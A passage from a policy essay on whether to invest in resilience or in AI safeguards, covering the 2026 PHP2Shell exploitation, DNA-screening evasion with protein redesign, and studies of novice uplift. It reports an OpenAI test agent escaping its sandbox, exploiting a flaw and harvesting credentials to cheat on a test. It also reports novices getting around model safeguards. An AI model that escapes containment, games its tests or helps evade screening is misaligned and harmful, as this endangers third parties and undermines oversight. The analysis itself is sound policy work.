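
| Date in 2026 | Event |
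|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw, and fixing it becomes the Foundation's top priority |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |
| 23 October | Another serious PHP flaw becomes public before there is a fix |
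| 26 October | The US government gives federal agencies three days to install the October fixes |
| 19 November | PHP is still preparing the fix for the other flaw |

The embargo lasted 71 days, from Calif's report to the release. During that time the Foundation's team sent fixes to the largest web hosts so that many sites would be protected before the details came out. Whittaker judges that the details mostly stayed secret and that this probably prevented a wave of break-ins.

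*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried the attack on one of its honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers, four days before the release. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October, apparently from several groups. Amazon could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaw or whether the attempts would have worked on real systems. The attacker may have received a leak or may have found the flaw independently. Calif and OpenAI had each found it independently on the same day in August, so maintainers should not expect a long embargo to keep hostile teams from finding a flaw too.

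### Taking websites offline

When the two PHP flaws became public, many owners shut their sites until they could install the fix. Finland closed its public government web services and Wikipedia's owner took down some of its systems, according to BBC reporting summarised in BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not fix the problem to consider going offline. The British government then ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

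Closing a site is a form of resilience that needs no special equipment. The owner accepts a small, certain loss to avoid risking a larger one. If a day offline costs £5,000 and a break-in would cost £1 million, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is more than 0.5 per cent. By the same calculation, staying open can be better for a site that people need urgently, such as one that gives medical advice.

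Security specialists have since asked whether the response was excessive, and Irei (2026) discusses this question in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. We cannot settle it from a low number of break-ins, because closing sites and installing fixes may have kept the number low. Tsai links to a better argument by the computer scientist Steve Bagley. He explains that the attack has to hit the same slot in the server's memory twice, which works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy server other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Many popular sites were therefore probably safer than their owners thought, though they had no good way of knowing this on 21 October.

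### What the attackers achieved

Attackers tried often but seldom succeeded. Riley (2026) reports millions of attempts by 22 October in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. A week later, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts in its own data. Both accounts of the number of attempts may be accurate, since one automated scan can produce a huge number of them and each company sees only part of the internet.

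The worst known case was a planned campaign that the security company Dream discovered on 25 October. Greig reports that the attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls that contained PHP. The attacker narrowed these to 240 that were in four countries and ran suitable versions, then broke into 24. Dream's own headline figure is 25 servers.

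The attack needed a version of PHP2Shell written for that firewall and a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. If one of these models had refused, the attacker would still have had the other two, but a fixed firewall would have resisted this attack whichever model they used. This is the best argument for spending more on repair, and it is stronger now that people can download models with considerable hacking skill.

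On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker only planted a web shell, a hidden page for sending commands to the machine later. Installing the PHP fix does not remove it. The other two seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attacker went further there. Dream thinks the attacker obtained passwords, private keys and a full list of the organisation's users, and probably still has access to its network. The organisation can replace its keys, but the attacker will still know how its network is arranged.

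The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes another break-in, this one at a European government body. The attackers accessed scrambled passwords and the secrets used for its two-step logins, and there were signs that they had used AI agents.

The risk of a break-in was very uneven. Few of the world's PHP installations are known to have been broken into, but one in ten of the firewalls on the attacker's final list were. The owners of those firewalls could have learned very little about their own risk from an average across all websites.

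### Whether repair keeps up

According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), an article on the technology site Clubic, public databases recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws.

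The steady percentage is less reassuring than it sounds. If attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws in 2026, that is about 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The percentage includes only exploitation that someone noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn. It also doesn't measure damage, so PHP2Shell counts as two flaws, just as two exploited flaws in a program with a few hundred users would.

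The percentage may also rise. Most flaws have never been worth the days of skilled work it takes to turn them into a reliable attack, and AI is reducing that work. In a test that Siddik describes, models received inputs that triggered 898 known flaws and had to develop those inputs into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding with 157, and stronger models have come out since.

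Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in important software and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 per cent of the total.

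The 4 per cent figure is a snapshot that includes reports maintainers may have received only days earlier. A project that fixed every flaw within three months would still have a low rate if most of the reports had arrived last month. Some reports may be duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without anyone updating the ledger. On the other hand, "fixed" means only that a corrected version exists, and many owners may still be running the old one. The ledger therefore shows a large backlog but not whether maintainers are catching up.

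Maintainers also don't need to fix every flaw in the backlog at once. If the 4,866 flaws were typical, attackers would exploit about 68 of them. Fixing those first would prevent most of the harm with a small part of the work. Maintainers can't reliably identify them in advance, but they can start with flaws that a stranger can reach over the internet in widely used software.

Sorting the reports takes time too. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker describes PHP as badly underfunded, with more reports coming in and about the same number of contributors. Paying another maintainer would shorten the queue of reports, which paying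 for another AI search of PHP's code would lengthen.

Installation is slower still. The security firm Qualys found that owners had updated about 199,000 of roughly 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13 per cent, within 12 hours of the release, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a security vendor's newsletter. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many owners first had to find out whether they used PHP at all, then where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked.

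Twelve hours is too short to judge by, and some installations matter more than others. A single web host can protect a huge number of sites by applying the fixes across its whole network, as DreamHost did. Some suppliers also add a fix without changing the version number, so a count based on version numbers would miss those machines. Still, the figure shows that most owners had not acted before attackers could study the fix.

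### The Hugging Face incident

Owners need AI for more than finding flaws. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agent left the test environment. This was an accident rather than misuse, but Hugging Face had to respond much as it would have to a criminal attack.

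Siddik pieces the events together from the two companies' early accounts. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally protect its models because they would have interfered with the test. The agent could reach the outside only through an internal server that supplied software packages. It was looking for internet access and for secret information that would let it cheat on the test, and it got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server. It then collected login details, moved from one system to another and carried out thousands of actions.

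Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish the staff from attackers. They still reconstructed the events in hours with AI help, far faster than people could have read through thousands of actions.

Output hardening hindered recovery here. Moving money from hardening to recovery would not have solved the problem, because the responders lacked permission to use a less restricted model. A company can arrange that access, but it has to do so before a break-in, when the need seems least urgent. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that passwords found in the attack data stay inside the company.

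Anthropic later reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents in which models reached real organisations' systems. The instructions described the test environment, supplied by an outside company, as an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet. Siddik sensibly concludes that developers should check the test environment as carefully as the model. The two companies' reports do not show how often such escapes happen.

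### Who gains when both sides have the same models

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before they release it, and one good fix protects everyone who installs it. The PHP2Shell flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, but attackers can no longer use them against an updated server. If AI removes old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, software will eventually become harder to attack.

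Attackers have the advantage in the meantime. They need only one flaw they can exploit, and they do not care if their code crashes a few servers. The PHP team had to agree on a change that would not break other people's websites. AI has sped up finding flaws and writing attacks more than it has sped up agreeing on fixes or installing them on millions of separate machines.

The outcome therefore depends less on the models than on how quickly an owner can act. A large web host with its own engineers probably gains, because it hears of serious flaws early and can update everything at once. But a dentist whose website was built by a contractor years ago probably loses, because nobody maintains the site and an attacker no longer needs much skill to find it.

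Early access to better models helps defenders only if they can use the time. PHP's maintainers had Claude Mythos scan their code earlier in 2026, but the fix took until late October. Toner's adaptation buffer would need to cover that work and the time spent installing the fix.

### Systems that owners cannot fix quickly

The October release patched four recent versions of PHP, from 8.2 to 8.5, but the flaws affect every version since 5.4. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) warns that many servers run outdated versions. To get the fix, their owners have to move to a newer version, and the move can break a website written for the old one.

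The owner of a firewall or another sealed device usually has to wait for the manufacturer to issue a fix, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the device. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Greig that owners should quickly replace such devices if they contain the PHP flaws. He expects attackers to look for industrial equipment the way Dream's attacker looked for firewalls. A factory or water company may have to stop its machinery to restart the control system for an update.

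Sometimes there is no fix to install. Owners had waited 27 days for a fix to the other PHP flaw when Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) appeared.

Owners can reduce the risk while they wait to update. Attackers exploiting PHP2Shell were using a feature that reports the progress of file uploads, so some owners switched it off. Qualys recommended this as a way to gain time, but one of PHP's core developers said only an update would solve the problem. Owners who can do without an internet connection can disconnect the device, which is more reliable.

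These owners would lose the most if AI developers weakened safeguards against hacking too soon. A web host that updates its servers within a day gains little from a model's refusal to help hackers.

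## Biological weapons, where the worst damage cannot be undone

Biological weapons kill or sicken people with a living agent, such as a virus, or with a toxin that a living thing produces. The comparison with damage control is weakest here, because deaths cannot be reversed the way a hacked server can be rebuilt from a backup. AI developers have put some of their strongest safeguards around this subject.

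### Harm that spreads and cannot be repaired

The US Navy counts USS Stark as a ship its crew saved, although 37 men died. That makes sense for a warship, because the navy got the ship back into service. In a biological attack, the deaths are the main damage, and reopening schools and hospitals afterwards restores only the smaller part of what people lost.

Contagion makes the problem worse. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, but a contagious agent spreads to people the attacker never aimed at, including people in other countries. If 100 people catch a disease on the first day and cases double every five days, there are 3,200 cases after 25 days and 25,600 after 40. A health service that notices the outbreak on day 25 instead of day 40 has an eighth as many cases to deal with.

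A single successful attack may also be enough to cause irreversible damage. If 50 groups each make one independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A bank could stay in business if 1 per cent of fraud attempts worked, but a defence against pandemic weapons that failed as often would be a poor one.

Recovery still has some value, but how much depends on the biological agent. A public-health response mostly prevents deaths among people infected after the attack is noticed. There are almost no such deaths after a toxin attack, but they make up nearly all of the total in a long epidemic, so a response could protect the most people against the agents that could do the most damage.

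### Where defenders can stop an attack

An attacker needs more than advice from an AI model. Most of the later steps involve materials, equipment or other people, which gives defenders several more chances to detect or stop the attack.

| Stage | Main defences | Prevention or recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an AI model for help | Refusals, filters, removing material from training | Prevention |
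| Ordering DNA | Suppliers screen orders and check customers | Prevention |
| Laboratory work | Rules on who may handle dangerous agents, and colleagues who report suspicions | Prevention |
| Release | Police and intelligence work; good ventilation and masks | Prevention |
| First infections | Disease surveillance through doctors, laboratories and sewage tests | Too late for the first victims, prevention for everyone else |
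| Wider outbreak | Vaccines, isolation and treatment | Vaccines and isolation prevent new cases; treatment is recovery |

Most of the measures after the first row are prevention, though people who want to look beyond the model often call them all resilience. DNA screening works much like an AI filter. The supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuses it if they match. Only treating the sick and restoring services afterwards closely resemble what the crew did on Stark.

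*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), divides the field in a similar way. Despite its title, it has a chapter on prevention, which covers AI models, biological data, DNA orders and the regulation of laboratories. Separate chapters cover detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. In biology, then, moving effort from output hardening to the next few rows of the table would mean replacing one barrier with another.

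### The Microsoft-led study of DNA screening

Biologists have long ordered custom DNA from companies. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the customer sends the sequence and receives a vial within days. Before making the DNA, suppliers that screen their orders use software to check the sequence for resemblances to known toxins and pathogens.

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI could defeat this software. Proteins are chains of smaller units, and two chains with rather different units can fold into a similar shape and do the same job. Horvitz compares redesigning a protein this way to paraphrasing a sentence. Software that recognises only the original version may miss the redesigned one.

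The team used freely available protein-design tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, this produced roughly 76,000 variants. The team then ran the DNA sequences for these variants through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one screening tool caught only about 23 per cent of the redesigned proteins. Most of the software makers then issued updates, after which the tools caught an average of 72 per cent.

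Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues give a higher figure in their own summary, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work like the originals. Both figures can be right, because redesigning a protein often ruins it. Missing a variant that doesn't work does no harm, so the 97 per cent figure is more relevant, but it depends on a computer's prediction of which variants would work.

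How much the update helped is harder to judge, because the 23 per cent figure is for one tool and the 72 per cent figure is an average over several, some of which had done better from the start.

The repair went more smoothly than PHP's because only a few software makers had to write updates, whereas PHP's fixes had to reach millions of separate machines. Even after publication, the researchers withheld some data and asked a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to decide who may see it. However, Ticong notes that some DNA suppliers do not screen orders at all, so software updates do not help catch dangerous orders placed with them.

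### Whether the redesigned proteins would work

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the study but pointed out that nobody had checked whether the designs would behave like the originals, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Making the designs could break the treaties against biological weapons.

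Ikonomova, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* by redesigning harmless proteins and testing those in a laboratory. They found that a design could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. Checking the designs also took a good deal of time, money and skill.

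This is reassuring about 2025 but less informative about later tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a July 2026 follow-up by the original researchers, found that the updated software was effective against widely used design tools. The researchers expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. The long-term answer would be software that predicts what a protein does instead of comparing it with known ones, but no version is ready for suppliers to use yet.

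Few people seem to have tried to buy dangerous DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, told reporters that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. He thinks the number of people really trying to misuse the technology may be very close to zero. His figure excludes any orders that the screening software missed, and some people may not have tried because they knew that Twist screens orders. Even so, it suggests that attempts to buy dangerous DNA are far rarer than attempts to break into computers, which helps defenders a great deal when a single success could do so much harm.

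Another advantage of screening over a chatbot's filter is that a refused order leaves a record, because the customer has to give the supplier a name, a means of payment and a delivery address. Someone who rewords a refused question to a chatbot risks much less.

### Screening rules in 2026

Until recently, American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the US government published a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. 王 (2026) explains in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that these suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

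Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary screening to screening that must be verified is real progress. The critics whom 王 quotes mostly object that the policy leaves too much out. It applies only in the United States and does not bind researchers without federal money. It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy those back. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to do much of the work in a short time and may not get enough money.

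The exemption for privately funded buyers is the most serious gap, since a person planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. It may matter less if suppliers decide to treat all customers alike, as Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the rules to everyone, and says the text of a suitable law already exists.

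Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That seems plausible for large suppliers, but a small one with no American customers has no such reason to screen.

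Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) adds a goal that 90 per cent of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would screen well. The share of orders screened well could be much higher, since a few large companies sell much of the DNA. But an attacker would need only one supplier that doesn't screen well, so Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers and governments to avoid revealing which ones are lax.

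### Disease surveillance and vaccines

Once someone has released an agent, the response cannot start until a doctor, laboratory or monitoring system detects something unusual. An attack may at first look like an ordinary outbreak, and patients may go to different hospitals that each see only one or two cases. Testing sewage can help because it covers people who have not gone to a doctor. But a routine test finds only the diseases it is designed to detect, and an attacker might use something else. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also detect unfamiliar agents, but it costs more.

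The United States set up a national sewage-monitoring programme in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised a national network for spotting outbreaks, and an EU directive adopted in 2024 requires member states to monitor sewage for signs of disease. These systems were mostly a response to natural epidemics, and they vary widely in how many places they cover and how quickly they report.

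The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say COVID-19 exposed failures in disease monitoring, and they want a system that is always ready. Governments tend to build such systems during an emergency and cut them afterwards, much as the Royal Navy relaxed its fire-safety standards in peacetime.

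Vaccines take longer than detection. In 2020, regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, far faster than ever before. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of 100 days. If cases doubled every five days, they would multiply about a millionfold in that time. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and the disease runs out of people to infect, but even with a vaccine that fast, countries would need masks, isolation and tracing to hold back the spread until it arrived.

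### How much AI helps a novice

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

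| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through nearly every task. But they named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show people what to do with their hands.

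The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, as a real attacker would. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. It advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

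AI helps much more with work that can be done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems of this kind, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, although the study had only 57 participants. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

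One explanation for the gap between paper and laboratory is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by practice. If it were the only one, better chatbots would change little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's records and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect a new trial to find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for safety. All of these writers work with SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological threats, so an independent trial with current models would be more useful than another reanalysis.

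The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence that the models of that summer did not turn many novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Experts may also be a bigger worry than novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can now do some biological design work themselves, which lets experts test far more designs than before. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and points out that no law required the company to act.

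### Whether to keep the filters or spend more elsewhere

The case for keeping output hardening is that if nobody can undo the harm, preventing it deserves more effort. The best filters for biology also cost little to run and block fairly few legitimate users, and they hinder people without expertise the most.

Others put physical and public-health defences first because they work whatever model the attacker used. A supplier that refuses to make a dangerous sequence stops a customer whether the design came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Vaccines and well-prepared hospitals also protect against natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and that governments should invest more in vaccines and hospital preparedness.

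Each side correctly identifies weaknesses in the other's approach. Filters on hosted models don't prevent misuse of open-weight ones, and a scientist with a plausible project may get past both a filter and a supplier's customer check. Physical defences have gaps that will take years to close, and the last of these defences start working only after people are ill.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the failure rates of the two layers multiply. Suppose filters stop nine in ten attackers, and DNA screening independently stops nine in ten of the rest. One in 100 then gets past both. Without the filters, screening would have to cut its failure rate from 10% to 1% to keep the risk the same. An improvement that large is possible, but a government should want to see it before anyone removes the filters.

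The layers may also be less independent than this assumes. The Microsoft-led study showed that AI design tools could weaken DNA screening, and agents are making those tools easier to use. An attacker with a capable open-weight agent might therefore get past the filters and also be more likely to evade the screening. That is a reason to strengthen screening now, while the updated software still works.

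Weakening filters would not free up money for vaccines, because AI companies and governments have separate budgets. Goemans and colleagues treat resilience as a complement to controls on models rather than a replacement, and the evidence on biological weapons supports this view.

### Nuclear weapons at sea

After 1945, naval planners expected a nuclear hit to destroy a ship outright, so armour and damage control seemed pointless. They concentrated on avoiding the hit, for example by spreading ships out so that one bomb could not reach several, and by trying to destroy bombers before they came within range. This precedent suggests that a defender who cannot recover from a successful attack should devote more resources to the early layers of defence, which for biological weapons include filters and DNA screening.

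The precedent is imperfect because, unlike a government with nuclear weapons, a small group that released a pathogen might hope to avoid being identified. Better attribution would reduce that hope and might deter a government, but it would do little to deter people who did not expect to survive or did not care about being caught.

The naval planners also went too far. Ships at some distance from a nuclear explosion could survive it, and navies fitted sprays to wash off radioactive fallout. When the nuclear threat began to recede, navies were still neglecting ships' ability to take a hit, as Hughes complained. The missiles that struck Sheffield and Stark carried ordinary explosives, and better fire protection would have helped both crews.

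Governments could make the same mistake with biological weapons. If they plan only for the worst imaginable pathogen, they may decide that hospitals and vaccines would be useless and put all their resources into prevention. They would then be badly prepared for a smaller attack or a natural epidemic, which are both more likely and in which doctors could save many more people.

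## Proposals to spend more on resilience, and when the shift pays

Most researchers who want more spending on resilience want it in addition to prevention. They disagree about how much prevention can still do once capable models are widely available.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying misuse

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability, which spreads to users. Someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm leads to further damage. Refusals, filters and limits on access act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean everything that acts on the last three.

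Adaptation can mean avoidance, defence or remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company could avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It could defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it could store false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that bought the stolen files would not know which to trust.

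Only the remedy resembles damage control on a ship. The other measures, like DNA screening, are prevention outside the model.

Bernardi and colleagues' main argument for adaptation is that the cost of training is falling, a point Toner also uses. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Bernardi and colleagues add that as the number of developers grows, some will leave out safeguards.

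Bernardi and colleagues compare the problem with climate change, where governments try to reduce emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. A country that builds flood walls still has reason to cut its emissions, and the paper describes adaptation to AI as a complement to safeguards. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance. The paper asks for sufficient funding for adaptation to AI but does not propose a share.

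### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting models

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and recommend resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that if this is right, drastic measures designed to control a superintelligent machine would make things much worse.

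Kapoor and Narayanan restated the case in 2026, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They concede that their argument about slow economic change is no reason to worry less about misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a company to reorganise around a new tool.

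They object to restricting access to models mainly because everything then depends on one barrier. Like Toner, they doubt that controls on AI can last as nuclear ones have, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. A discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly make the controls ineffective. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on the controls and neglected other preparations. Enforcing the controls would also require more and more power over what people may publish, including open-weight models.

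Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that look for software flaws by trying huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. The example is encouraging, but fuzzers leave most of the work of building an attack to a person, and current AI models can do much of that work too. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier changes were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites before defenders caught up.

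These strong supporters of resilience accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They oppose government control over what companies may release. The 2026 essay does not ask companies to drop refusals or filters, so even they offer little support for cutting efforts to block harmful outputs.

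### Resilience as an additional layer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) treats resilience as one more layer of defence in depth and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Organisations have fairly mature plans for responding to hacking, for example, but tools for recognising AI-generated content are at an early stage. The report makes no policy recommendations.

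Much of the evidence for resilience comes from other fields, such as disaster planning. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital may restore its own computers after an attack and still be unable to treat patients if the company that supplies its blood tests is offline.

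The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists research priorities drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The new edition keeps these three areas and adds societal resilience, because the growth in misuse and accidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The retained areas include research on filtering training data and on making dangerous knowledge hard to restore once a developer has removed it.

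These groups overlap, so their agreement is only partly independent. Bengio chaired the safety report and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore document. Kapoor helped to write the safety report, and Narayanan was one of its advisers. The groups' shared view that resilience should complement safeguards is carefully considered, but it rests on little direct evidence about how well resilience works against AI misuse.

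### Objections to relying on resilience

If banks and hospitals become better at coping with attacks, AI developers may feel less pressure to prevent them. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but a critic could say that this is the problem. Supporters can reply that a government can pay for resilience and also set minimum standards for safeguards. That would work if regulators enforced the standards. The Singapore Consensus points out that developers could have avoided many recent incidents with existing methods, but that market incentives had not been enough to make them do so. A government that relied on developers to keep up their safeguards voluntarily would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

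Another worry is that the victims and the public end up paying. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their models might do, so they have limited reason to spend on reducing it. The benefits of resilience are also spread thinly, so each organisation is tempted to leave the spending to others. Governments can change this by making developers liable for some of the damage, or by offering tax credits to organisations that protect themselves.

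The sums committed to resilience so far are small. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million resilience fund, Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and OpenAI committed $50 million to several causes, including public understanding of AI. Even if all $62 million counted as resilience, it would be less than 0.2 per cent of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

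Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting models also harms everyone who would have used them well, because they lose access. This is true, but it does not help a water company that has no use for a model and still has to pay for protection against it. Liability would not always help either, because if an attacker used an open-weight model on a private computer, the company might never find out whose model it was.

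Institutions may also adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known, and the Singapore contributors are unsure whether institutions will adapt fast enough to cope with AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience in the United States needs new laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government handles badly, while a president can order a restriction alone. They answer that the country will need to get better at ordinary policymaking for later technologies as well.

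That is a good argument for reform, but it gives no reason to expect reform before the next generation of models. In the meantime, governments could start with measures that need few people's agreement, such as updating DNA-screening software.

Finally, some kinds of harm are irreparable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about AI systems escaping human control rather than misuse, but it makes a useful distinction between incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. A response plan helps only with the first kind. People can protect themselves against the second only beforehand, for instance by building physical switches to cut power quickly.

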